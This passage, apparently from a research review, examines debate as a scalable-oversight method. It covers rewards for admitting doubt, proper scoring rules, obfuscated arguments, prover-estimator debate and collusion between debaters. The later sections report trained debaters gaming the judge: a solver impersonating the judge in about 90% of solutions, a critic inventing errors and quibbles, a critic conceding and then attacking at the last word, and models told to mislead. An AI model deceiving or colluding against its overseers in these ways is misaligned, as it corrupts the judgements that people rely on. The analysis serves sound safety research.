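Among the people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while the rest were right 46% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to this kind of evidence. A judge could likewise treat a concession as evidence about the conceded point only. When Alice admits that her variable names are confusing, the judge can accept that and still check whether the program divides before it reaches the line that handles empty lists.

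## Admitting ignorance and leaving a question open

A debater can admit that nobody can settle the question, which is a more serious admission than saying that variable names are confusing. For example, if the instructions for Alice and Bob's program don't say what it should return for an empty list, a judge who had to choose between "correct" and "incorrect" would be guessing. But a debater who is losing also has an incentive to say that nobody can know.

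### A claim of ignorance that the opponent can attack

Irving and colleagues treat ignorance as a claim like any other, which a debater must defend against an opponent who gains by refuting it. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To refute her, Bob names an advantage of Bali, and Alice must answer with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds impossible to weigh against it. If she can't, Bob has refuted her claim.

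For example, suppose a debate is about who would win a board game from a certain position with perfect play, and the debate has room for only 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on for too long. To test this, they play it out, with Bob trying to win as fast as he can and Alice trying to delay her defeat. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate was long enough; otherwise, Alice's claim stands.

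Alice has to steer the game into a long line of play while Bob tries to stop her. It isn't enough for her to point out that long games exist, because they don't matter if the players can easily avoid them. Professional games of Go, for example, very rarely last more than 400 moves, but there are artificial ones that last more than 10<sup>47</sup>.

A smaller game shows when she can. The first player wants a high final score and the second wants a low one. The debate is about whether the second player can hold the score to 4 or less, and it has room for two moves.

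- *The claim of ignorance fails.* The second player can always reply with a move that leads to a score of 4 or 2. Longer lines of play exist, but the second player never has to enter them.
- *The claim of ignorance succeeds.* The first player can move to a position that leaves the second player with two choices: end the game at 10, which is too high, or play on beyond the second move. The second player plays on, and the debate runs out. With perfect play the score would be 5, but nobody can show this in two moves.

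Both debaters might instead jointly declare that the question is open. They would be right if the instructions don't mention empty lists, but wrong if a sentence on the third page covers them and both debaters overlooked it. The judge can't tell these cases apart, because neither debater had a reason to look for the sentence, and a large reward for joint declarations would give them a reason not to. If only Bob says the question is open, Alice can win by finding the sentence. If she doesn't produce it, that is some evidence that it doesn't exist, provided she is good at finding such sentences.

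### How much to reward doubt

Debaters will guess if the reward for claiming ignorance is too small, but if it is too large, they will argue that nobody can know anything for certain, and debate becomes useless.

Suppose a debater earns 1 for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and a fixed amount for leaving the question open. It should answer only if its chance of being right is greater than that amount. Imagine 100 questions on which it has a 95% chance of being right 60 times, a 70% chance 20 times and a 40% chance 20 times:

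| Payoff for leaving a question open | Questions answered | Expected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 3 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 0 |

These figures depend on the debater estimating its own odds accurately. Models that overestimate their chances, as Prasad and Nguyen's debaters did, would answer more questions than they should.

Irving and colleagues point out that developers would notice if debaters constantly pleaded ignorance, but might not notice a debater that gave a confident answer when it should have pleaded ignorance, unless its opponent could show that the confidence was unjustified. The second failure is also more harmful. Irving and colleagues call honest ignorance "fine" but warn that successful lies "could be disastrous". That is a reason to reward admissions of doubt generously and accept that some debates will produce no answer.

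### Recording partial doubt

Debaters often have uncertain evidence. Under the 2018 rules, Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's arguments to win, which is unfair to her if her case rests on several weak pieces of evidence. Suppose Alice offers five signs that a program is reliable and thinks each is 70% likely to hold up. She expects one or two to fail, so refuting one doesn't undermine her case.

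Irving and colleagues suggest requiring debaters to state their confidence in each point. A debater could then attack an opponent's weak point only if the opponent had overstated their confidence in it. The researchers add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the idea needs testing.

Separate percentages can also misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose Bob is sure that exactly one of two claims is false but can't tell which. If he gives each a 50% chance of being true, the judge may conclude that both have a 25% chance of being true together. Barnes and Christiano therefore let him make the second estimate depend on the first claim. He can say that the first claim is 50% likely to be true, and that if it is, the second is certainly false.

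Irving and colleagues suggest that the judge could give one debater any score from −1 to 1, and the other the opposite score. Graded scores let the judge express doubt, and they could also discourage a debater who expects to lose from gambling. In Go, a player who is behind may start a risky fight because a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one, and a debater has the same reason to take risks if the judge only picks a winner.

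Suppose Alice is slightly behind and will score −0.1 if she argues honestly. If she makes a misleading claim, there is a 30% chance that Bob misses it and she scores 0.5, and a 70% chance that he exposes it and she scores −0.8. When only winning counts, she should mislead the judge, since she has no other chance of winning. With graded scores, her expected result from misleading the judge is

0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.8 = −0.41,

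so she does better to argue honestly. Not every gamble is harmful, however. A losing debater may search for a subtle argument and find one that really matters.

Judges who report probabilities can supply these graded scores, but only if they report them honestly. When developers train a model to judge using questions with known answers, the reward should be a proper scoring rule. One such rule is the logarithmic rule that Barnes and Christiano proposed for debaters. Another is the *Brier score*, which Jiang and colleagues used to measure calibration. It is the squared gap between probability and outcome, so lower scores are better.

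Suppose a judge believes that Alice is 70% likely to be right. The table compares the Brier score with a simpler reward, equal to the probability that the judge gave to the right answer:

| Probability the judge reports | Expected simple reward (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

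A judge that is 70% confident does best to claim certainty under the simple reward, but to report 70% under the Brier score. Under the Brier score, reporting 90% reduces its expected reward as much as reporting 50%.

### Judges who may stay undecided

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023), a talk about research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, describes a debate in which the judge reports a level of confidence and need not choose a side. The debaters' rewards depend on that confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in Alice's answer, Alice receives a small reward and Bob receives a small penalty.

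The judge should become highly confident only after hearing fully satisfactory reasons. Alice may argue clearly, answer every objection and do much better than Bob, yet the judge should stay at 50% if she hasn't made a complete case. Bowman accepts that many debates will end undecided, as long as the judge is right about the ones that are settled.

An opponent makes the judge less likely to overlook something important. A sufficiently careful judge might seem not to need one, but Bowman doesn't want to depend on people's reasoning being that reliable.

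Bowman, who took part in the experiments of Michael and colleagues, reports that judges were confident in the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. Judges were right about 84% of the time, so they were less confident in more than half of their mistakes, and ignoring the less confident verdicts would have avoided those mistakes. The confident mistakes are more worrying because they remained after participants had practised for several hours a week over several months.

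This kind of debate can't settle a question if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. The debater with the wrong answer can exploit this. Suppose the judge would be 90% confident in Alice's correct answer after a clear debate. If Bob can confuse the judge enough to lower that confidence to 50%, he turns a heavy loss into a draw without making his own answer look right.

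### Forcing a draw

Bob can do this with an argument like the earlier 32-step one, which has a single false step that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are too hard for either debater to find. Bob says that the number has no factors. He picks a dividing point and makes two claims, that there is no factor below it and that there is none above it. Alice knows that at least one of these claims is false. If she could always tell which, she could keep narrowing the range until she had factored the number.

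Alice defends her own answer with a proof that the quick test is reliable. Bob objects to her proof the same way she objected to his argument, by saying that one of the steps must be wrong, although he doesn't know which. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it has a flaw somewhere. Every step of Alice's proof that the judge checks is right, but so is almost every step of Bob's argument.

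Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool judges. Alice could explain that checking a proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so somebody would probably have found a flaw in her proof if there were one. They worry more about physics, where they see no such obvious difference between honest and dishonest arguments. An expert may sense from long experience that an argument approaches a problem in the wrong way, but be unable to explain this to a layperson.

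The judge has three ways to treat a long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, and each has a cost:

| The judge's rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Accept the argument | Bob can win with a false answer |
| Leave the question open | Bob can force a draw when he is wrong |
| Reject the argument | Alice loses when her honest argument is long and delicate |

Barnes and colleagues used the first rule in 2019, which is how they noticed the problem. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough for the debaters to find any flaw in it, or robust enough that only a large number of flaws could make its conclusion false.

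### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate protocol that rejects arguments that depend on one undetectable flaw and rewards robust ones. Alice, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks it into parts. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
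2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She also divides the question into a few subclaims that together determine the answer.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. If Bob's new probabilities imply that his earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses. If they imply an error in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
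5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, the judge rules on the remaining claim, and the payoff depends on the difference between this ruling and Bob's last probability.

In earlier versions of debate, Bob had to know where the flaw was to attack it. In this version, he only has to express reasonable doubt, and Alice has to show that his doubt is unreasonable. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins.

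Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into five ranges and claims, for each one, that it doesn't contain the smallest factor. One range does contain it, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that each of the five claims is 80% likely to be true and that exactly one is false, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime.

Alice then picks a range and says that 80% is too low. If the judge could check the range, she would gain 0.2 four times out of five and lose 0.8 the other time. Her expected gain is

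0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

She would do no better by saying that 80% is too high. She could gain from Bob's uncertainty only if she knew more than he does about where the factor is.

Alice also receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw based on Bob's first probability. If he says there is a 90% chance that the answer is yes, the draw produces "yes" nine times out of ten. This reward lets her gain from being right when Bob is honest. If he is dishonest, he must eventually either correct himself or face the judge's ruling. Because the stakes rise with every round, she gains more at that point than she lost to his earlier lies.

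### What the proof guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a suitable argument can secure a certain positive average payoff no matter how Bob plays. They also prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. He needs more computation than she does, but only modestly more if she uses only a few subclaims at a time. So if Alice has suitable arguments for nearly all the questions, she does best by answering nearly all of them correctly.

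An argument is suitable if it meets two conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in it correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. To define stability, suppose that each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong. The argument is *ρ*-stable if the probability that these errors change the conclusion is never more than *ρ* × *ε*. A small *ρ* means a robust argument:

| Argument | Smallest possible *ρ* |
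|---|---|
| Two thirds of studies say that a drug works, and the majority decides | 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies say that it works, and the majority decides | 50 |
| A proof has 100 steps, and all of them must be right | 100 |

In the first case, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a quarter of the studies in favour, which is where the 4 comes from. In the second case, one wrong study is enough, and it could be any of the 50.

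The 100-step proof shows why stability matters. Suppose every step is right, but Bob says that exactly one is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the wrong one. He has denied the proof as a whole, but his probability for each step is off by only one percentage point. Alice can gain very little by correcting him on any single step.

Alice may lose even when she is right, if all her arguments are unstable. But Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's payoff whether or not her arguments are stable. The protocol resolves the balance problem cautiously, giving up some true answers to avoid rewarding false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could put mathematical claims into a form that a computer can check, and use this protocol for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

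The result has other limits:

- It concerns average payoffs over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular one.
- The bound on Bob's computation grows steeply with the number of subclaims. With five subclaims per round it includes a factor of about 33,000, and with ten, a factor of more than a billion.
- Bob's strategy is a reply to a strategy that Alice has already fixed. The proof constructs it with a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because each step requires the right answers. It shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one.

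The original version of the main theorem also contained an error caused by its definition of stability. A revision in July 2026 corrected the error.

### Showing that an argument is too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to something closer to the 2018 idea that a debater must defend a claim of ignorance. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either demonstrate that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute in the next round.

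If Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support her, Bob can show that a single mistake would reverse the result. If she says that two thirds support her, he can't make this objection. But for the majority to be false, at least a quarter of the studies she counts in her favour must be misrepresented or flawed. Bob can then pick one of them at random and have at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim, without knowing in advance where the false claims are.

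The chance falls as the debate gets longer. Over three rounds like this one, it is at least 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. The debate therefore has to run many times, and 200 runs would give Bob about a 96% chance of catching Alice at least once.

In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. But it covers only the same class of stable arguments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that it can ask for verdicts but has no information about how people reach them. More rounds of questioning won't overcome an argument's instability unless researchers can assume something more about human judgement.

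### A test with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that Michael and colleagues had used. The prover defended an answer and divided it into subclaims, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as the judge. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to minimise its Brier score. They trained the prover to reach correct answers and to find subclaims on which the estimator was wrong.

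Training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no useful information. The estimator's doubt was also hard to measure. In a comparison without training, the estimator sometimes gave no valid probability, and these failures appeared in the results as Brier scores of zero, the score a perfect forecaster would get.

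Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn through gradual updates, and they argue that larger models alone would not fix it. Their experiment can't establish this. Both players began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which probably couldn't answer many of the subclaims correctly. If so, the experiment failed to meet one of the proof's two conditions from the start. Training also lasted at most 100 rounds and updated the prover only every fifth round, so the prover had at most 20 updates in which to learn that honesty is rewarded.

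## Rewards for agreement and the risk of collusion

If both debaters can earn a large reward for admitting doubt, they can gain by cooperating, and the judge can no longer count on one of them to expose the other.

### What a shared payment does

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating a question, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0. They may instead jointly declare that nobody can settle the question, in which case each gets *r*. If either refuses, they argue and the judge picks a winner. Both believe that Alice would win with probability *p*.

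Alice will join the declaration only if *r* is at least *p*, and Bob only if *r* is at least 1 − *p*. If *r* is 0.5, both conditions hold only when the debaters are exactly evenly matched. A debater with a 51% chance of winning would refuse, so the judge would almost never hear that a question was doubtful. Raising *r* to 0.6 lets them declare doubt whenever *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. But declaring doubt then earns the pair 1.2 points in total, while arguing would earn them 1.

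| *r* | Both accept when *p* is | Pair's total payoff | Gain over arguing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | exactly 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The range of *p* in which both accept is 2*r* − 1 wide, and the pair's gain is also 2*r* − 1. If developers raise *r* to make honest doubt easier to declare, they therefore make false doubt more profitable by the same amount. At *r* = 0.6, two debaters who always declare doubt, whether or not the question has an answer, each earn 0.6, compared with an average of 0.5 from arguing.

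Overconfidence further raises the reward needed to get debaters to admit doubt honestly. Two debaters as confident as Prasad and Nguyen's, who started at 73% on average, would not declare doubt for a reward below 0.73. With a reward of 0.73, a pair that always declared doubt would receive almost 50% more than a pair that argued.

A claim of ignorance that the opponent can attack avoids this problem, because one debater's gain is still the other's loss.

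### Repeated debates and copies of one model

In a single debate, the stronger side has a good reason not to declare doubt. If Alice has a 90% chance of winning, she expects a reward of 0.9 from arguing and only 0.6 from declaring doubt. Two debaters will keep declaring doubt in every debate only if something compensates the stronger one for the lost reward.

Future debates could give the stronger debater a reason to declare doubt. Suppose one side always has a 90% chance of winning, and Alice and Bob are equally likely to be on that side each time. The stronger debater gives up 0.3 by declaring doubt today. If refusing would end the arrangement, that debater would average 0.5 instead of 0.6 in every later debate, a loss of 0.1 each time. The arrangement is worth keeping if the two expect at least three more debates. When *r* is 0.5, the arrangement adds nothing in later debates, so no amount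 of repetition would sustain it.

Irving and colleagues make the same point about debate in general. Debaters might remember earlier debates and use what they learned, but in a zero-sum game a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate separately. This no longer holds if debaters get a bonus for agreeing. Developers who wanted to offer such a bonus would have to ensure that debaters had no memory of past opponents and no stake in future rewards.

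When both debaters are copies of one model, that model receives both sides' rewards. Whether this creates a shared interest without any memory depends on how training assigns credit. In the debate where Alice has a 90% chance of winning, declaring doubt earns a combined reward of 1.2 and arguing earns 1, so the model learns to declare doubt if training reinforces whatever raises the combined reward. If training instead compares Alice's possible moves by her own reward alone, arguing earns 0.9 and declaring doubt earns 0.6, so the model learns to argue.

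Kenton and colleagues used the second method in their 2026 experiments. Their software picks one turn of a debate, generates several alternative versions of it and continues the debate from each one to a verdict. It then updates the model only on that turn, so Bob's reward never reinforces anything Alice wrote.

Demski thinks that worries about collusion tend to treat the training process too much like a person. Demski's example is the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A person might see the benefit of cooperating, but training on immediate rewards alone teaches both players to betray. The one exception Demski allows is a model that has come to pursue longer-term aims of its own, which might cooperate with its copy even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

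### The case for keeping the game zero-sum

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that a computer could apply, so the reward would have to depend on whether the debaters seem honest. Two debaters can seem honest by telling lies that fit together. The judge would normally rely on one debater to expose the other's lies, but under this rule, a debater who does so also loses the reward for joint honesty.

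Suppose a debate pays 1 to each debater if both seem honest, and 1 to a debater who exposes the other's lie. Bob notices that Alice is lying. He earns 1 if he keeps quiet and 1 if he exposes her, but less if he accuses her and the judge doesn't believe him. He therefore does best to say nothing, even if he and Alice haven't agreed to collude.

In a 2020 passage that *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes, Vojtěch Kovařík extended the argument to rules that look much more harmless. In a zero-sum debate, Bob always gains by exposing a flaw in Alice's case. If the total payoff can vary, he also has to consider whether objecting will reduce their combined payoff.

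In Kovařík's example, a debater notices a flaw that is fatal but hard to explain. Pointing it out would improve the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but there is a 10% chance that it would confuse the judge. To fill in the numbers, let Bob have a 50% chance of winning if he says nothing, and a 55% chance if he speaks and the judge isn't confused:

| If the judge is confused | Bob stays silent | Bob points out the flaw |
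|---|---|---|
| The debate is a draw, worth 0.5 to each | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 |
| Both debaters lose | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

The second rule penalises debaters for leaving the judge confused. Kovařík thinks it would probably improve discussions between people, but in an AI debate it would lead Bob to hide a fatal flaw. Kovařík is equally wary of rewarding both debaters when both propose good solutions. He suggests imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and distrusting any rule that would give them a conflict of interest.

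The example shows that a particular penalty can keep a debater from raising a valid objection, but not that every departure from zero-sum payoffs will, or how large the effect would be. If the chance of confusion were smaller, say 5%, Bob would expect 0.95 × 0.55 ≈ 0.52 even under the second rule, and he would speak.

### Demski's defence, and where it fails

Demski started from much the same place but reached the opposite conclusion. In Demski's game, a debater who successfully refutes an argument gains one point and the opponent loses two, while a debater who concedes loses nothing. Demski reads Kovařík's example as an argument against penalising unclear debates, and this scoring doesn't penalise them.

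But Demski agrees that the wider worry applies. Suppose each debater can always find something that will convince the judge for the moment. If they refute each other once, each gains one point and loses two, finishing a point worse off than if neither had objected. Demski compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, except that the players take turns and either can leave at any time by conceding.

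Under this scoring, both honest and wary debaters concede so early that the later stages of the debate rarely happen. The debaters then get little practice at answering dishonest objections and may lose the skill altogether, as in the training cycle that Irving and colleagues feared.

Rohin Shah, who later worked on Kenton and colleagues' experiments, challenged the scheme in comments on the essay. Suppose Alice opens with a false claim, and Bob has an honest refutation that is certain to convince the judge. If Alice has a probability *t* of producing a convincing false reply, Bob's expected gain from speaking is 1 − 2*t*. When *t* is above one half, he should concede and let the false claim stand. In a zero-sum debate, by contrast, Bob is already losing, so he has good reason to try the refutation. Demski accepted that this was a serious problem and that the scheme works only if *t* stays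 below one half in every case.

Demski worried that the loser in a zero-sum debate would never stop arguing. A debater with no honest reply left would give a dishonest one, the opponent would answer it, and the result would depend on who spoke last. Shah replied that this matters only if convincing false replies never run out. If they run out within the length of the debate, the honest side gets the last word and wins. Otherwise, every statement, true or false, has a convincing answer, so the debaters can't tell honest play from dishonest play, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy.

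Demski largely accepted this, but suspected that convincing false replies always exist and are just harder to find than true ones. In that case, training might still arrive at honesty first, and the scoring would matter less than how quickly debaters learned to find false replies. Their disagreement about payoffs had become a question about how often a false objection still convinces a judge after an honest answer.

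Demski saw another advantage in letting both sides concede. If developers could detect when a model was trying to mislead the judge, they could penalise it for doing so. The penalty does no harm in Demski's game, because both debaters can be honest. Demski thought that a zero-sum debate always needs a dishonest side, so the penalty might halt training. Irving and colleagues dispute that one side must be dishonest, since their debaters may give the same answer, and Shah likewise expected both to be honest if they answered simultaneously.

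### When copies agree too early

Agreement can also become routine even when no debater gains from it. Copies of one model often give the same answer to a question. The judge then has no disagreement to settle, and the developers learn nothing about whether the shared answer is right.

Demski had raised this difficulty in an earlier essay about how people should judge debates. One respondent suggested discarding matching answers and sampling again until the debaters differ, and said that training has probably finished if nearly all the answers still match. Demski was not convinced, because two copies may agree from the beginning, long before their answers are any good. Developers could instead add a bonus for varied answers early in training and gradually withdraw it. The bonus would reward disagreement for its own sake, so some of the new answers will be worse, but the debaters will have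 differing answers to argue about.

Demski also relayed a more radical idea from Scott Garrabrant: give the debaters unrelated claims to defend. Each also criticises the other's defence, and the judge decides which side did better overall. The debaters can't give identical answers, and neither can save effort by endorsing the other's. However, the judge has to compare arguments on different subjects, such as irrigation and tax law.

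The same essay describes how a judge's trust can discourage objections. For example, the debaters might have to add up a long list of numbers for a judge who can add only two at a time. Late in training, the first debater is nearly always right and the judge knows it, so the judge tends to dismiss the second debater's objections to the total. The second debater then gains nothing by checking the sum and may stop checking. This looks the same as collusion from the outside, but it can happen whenever the judge votes for the answer that seems more likely to be true.

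### What critics learned to do with the chance to agree

Early training experiments can't show whether debaters would collude, because their rules made agreement impossible. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) assigned each debater one of two possible answers to a question about a long story. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but a debater assigned the wrong answer could admit this only by helping its opponent win.

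Kenton and colleagues gave their critic that choice. Alice solved a competition maths problem, and Bob, the same model in a different role, wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words. Both were versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own and did not change during training. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

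| Training method | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge rates Alice alone | 72.6% |
| Judge rates Alice after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Software compares Alice's answer with the known one | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first method and the third. The improvement is small, and the statistical test overstates its certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. More importantly, debate prevented the later fall in accuracy. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training.

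Early in training, Bob often conceded, as his instructions told him to do when Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, because confirming a correct solution usually earned him nothing, while a quibble that won over one of the judge's eight votes earned 0.125. He learned, for example, to complain that the problem didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex. A second version of the prompt told him never to suggest that the solution was correct, and it led to the same behaviour, so the instruction made no difference under this payoff.

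In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues accept this. They discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so they compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. He may even lie. This is reasonable if the developers only want a better Alice, but a judge could not learn anything from Bob's agreement, because training has removed it.

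Bob was a poor advocate, too, writing in capital letters and announcing catastrophic flaws. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob wrote at length and won on almost every problem. Word limits kept the contest balanced but left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake.

Some of the preliminary runs allowed draws. They did no better than training Alice without an opponent, and possibly worse. This is the most direct test so far of rewarding debaters for not opposing each other, but a few early runs don't rule out that other ways of rewarding a draw could work.

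A second experiment from 2026, by Wells and colleagues, shows what can happen to a concession when the critic speaks twice. Kenton and colleagues discuss it as the closest parallel to their own. Both debaters were copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. One debater solved a mathematics problem, the critic commented, the solver replied, and the critic spoke last. The critic could agree at any point, but its reward depended on persuading the judge to reject the solution.

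The critic learned to say in its first comment that the solution appeared correct, and then to denounce it in its final one, when the solver could no longer answer. After about 50 rounds of training, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The solutions still kept improving, and ended up better than those from training without a critic but worse than those from training on the right answers. These results come from one run of each protocol. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the protocols produced similar solutions, and the critic developed its habit more slowly.

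The critic's first comment in those debates was a concession it could withdraw without penalty. Krabbe's rules would have made the critic give up something in exchange for withdrawing it, and Elasky and colleagues' protocol would have held the critic to its first opinion. The experimenters suggest having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, or penalising the critic heavily when the solver shows that an objection is spurious. Simultaneous closing statements would take away the critic's last word but still let it agree and then attack.

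### A pair told to mislead the judge

None of these debaters shared a goal. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing a shared goal when they instructed both sides to mislead. Alice had to give a wrong answer, and Bob had to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by supporting Alice when she was wrong and attacking her when she was right. The judge was weaker than usual because the experimenters had switched off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words.

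At first, models with these instructions largely followed them. Alice jumped to answers that her own working did not support, and once wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. Bob overlooked obvious errors or accepted plainly false mathematics. But whenever he helped a wrong solution get past the judge, only Alice received the reward.

The partnership broke down as training went on. Alice went back to solving the problems, and her best accuracy roughly matched that of debates without the misleading instructions. Bob was still dishonest and claimed to find arithmetic errors in Alice's work that weren't there, and the weakened judge often believed him.

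This is some evidence that opposed rewards can end initial cooperation between two models. The evidence is limited because the effect of a sentence in a prompt is much easier to train away than an aim the model has already acquired, and Kenton and colleagues leave that harder case for later work. They also did not test a bonus for agreement, which would have rewarded the models for continuing to cooperate.

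Kenton and colleagues argue that debate is informative only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. Two systems that were already misaligned could easily agree to fool the judge, so developers should not expect much from introducing debate at that point. Kenton and colleagues therefore plan to start with models that are not yet inclined to collude, train them under rules that never make collusion the better move, and only then use full debates to check the models' work.

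They also looked for the cycle in which honest debaters forget how to catch lies, by matching versions of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, then both levelled off, with no clear sign of cycling. Irving and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of older opponents to train against if cycles do appear, although this is not guaranteed to work.

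### Bringing in a critic from outside

If developers still want to pay for joint declarations, they can pay somebody else to overturn them. Let a third system, Carol, review every question that Alice and Bob declare open. If she settles it to the judge's satisfaction, she is rewarded and they receive nothing. When she succeeds on a fraction *q* of the questions that have answers, declaring false doubt pays the pair

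*r* × (1 − *q*)

each. With *r* at 0.6, this falls below the 0.5 they would average by arguing once *q* exceeds one sixth. On questions that really are open, Carol finds nothing and the pair keeps the full payment. At *r* = 0.75, she would have to succeed a third of the time.

Carol has to be good enough to find what two capable debaters missed or concealed. If she is another copy of the debaters' model, she may well make the same mistakes. She must also have no share in their reward, or all three will have an incentive to collude.

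The evidence on outside critics is mixed. When Kenton and colleagues used existing models as critics without training them alongside Alice, the results were no better than with no critic. They conclude that the two must learn together. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating many candidate critiques and selecting the ones that did best, and found that adding a critic made verdicts more accurate but optimising it added little. The first result suggests that an outside critic falls behind as Alice learns new strategies, while the second suggests that an untrained critic provides most of the benefit anyway, at least before Alice has had long to adapt.

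Irving and colleagues propose dividing the work further, with a new pair of debaters for every turn. The Alice who writes the seventh statement then has no reason to defend a lie or a slip by the Alice who wrote the second. The judge rates each pair separately, so every turn remains zero-sum. Judging each turn is much harder than judging the whole debate. An amateur can see who won a game of Go by counting the score, but can't say which moves lost it.

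They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal computations, which they think would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. But this wouldn't change a debater's motives, and Bob will report what he finds in Alice's computations only if he gets a higher reward for reporting it than for keeping quiet.

### Checking against known answers

Developers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know and give no reward when the debaters jointly declare doubt about them. The arithmetic is the same as for Carol. If one in five of the answerable questions is a check that the debaters can't recognise, falsely declaring doubt earns them an average of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, slightly less than arguing.

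Known answers also make it possible to reward a critic for agreeing correctly. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a fixed Alice. In one version, Bob was rewarded for supporting correct solutions and criticising wrong ones, and he learned to tell them apart reasonably well. His quibbling in the main experiment therefore doesn't show that he couldn't recognise a correct solution. Bob and Alice also share no reward that could encourage collusion, since his depends on the answer and not on how she does.

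In the other version, Bob earned his reward only if he brought the judge to the right verdict, and he improved slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too inconsistent for him to learn from, or that it changed its verdicts too rarely. A critic can evidently learn when to concede faster than it can learn to convince a weak judge that the concession is correct.

A model's own verdicts aren't a safe substitute for known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that training on these verdicts assumes they track whether an answer is correct, and shows that this assumption fails. But developers need debate most on questions without known answers, and the questions they can check may be easier or of a different kind. If two debaters could recognise the checkable questions, they would have reason to argue honestly on those and declare doubt on everything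 else.
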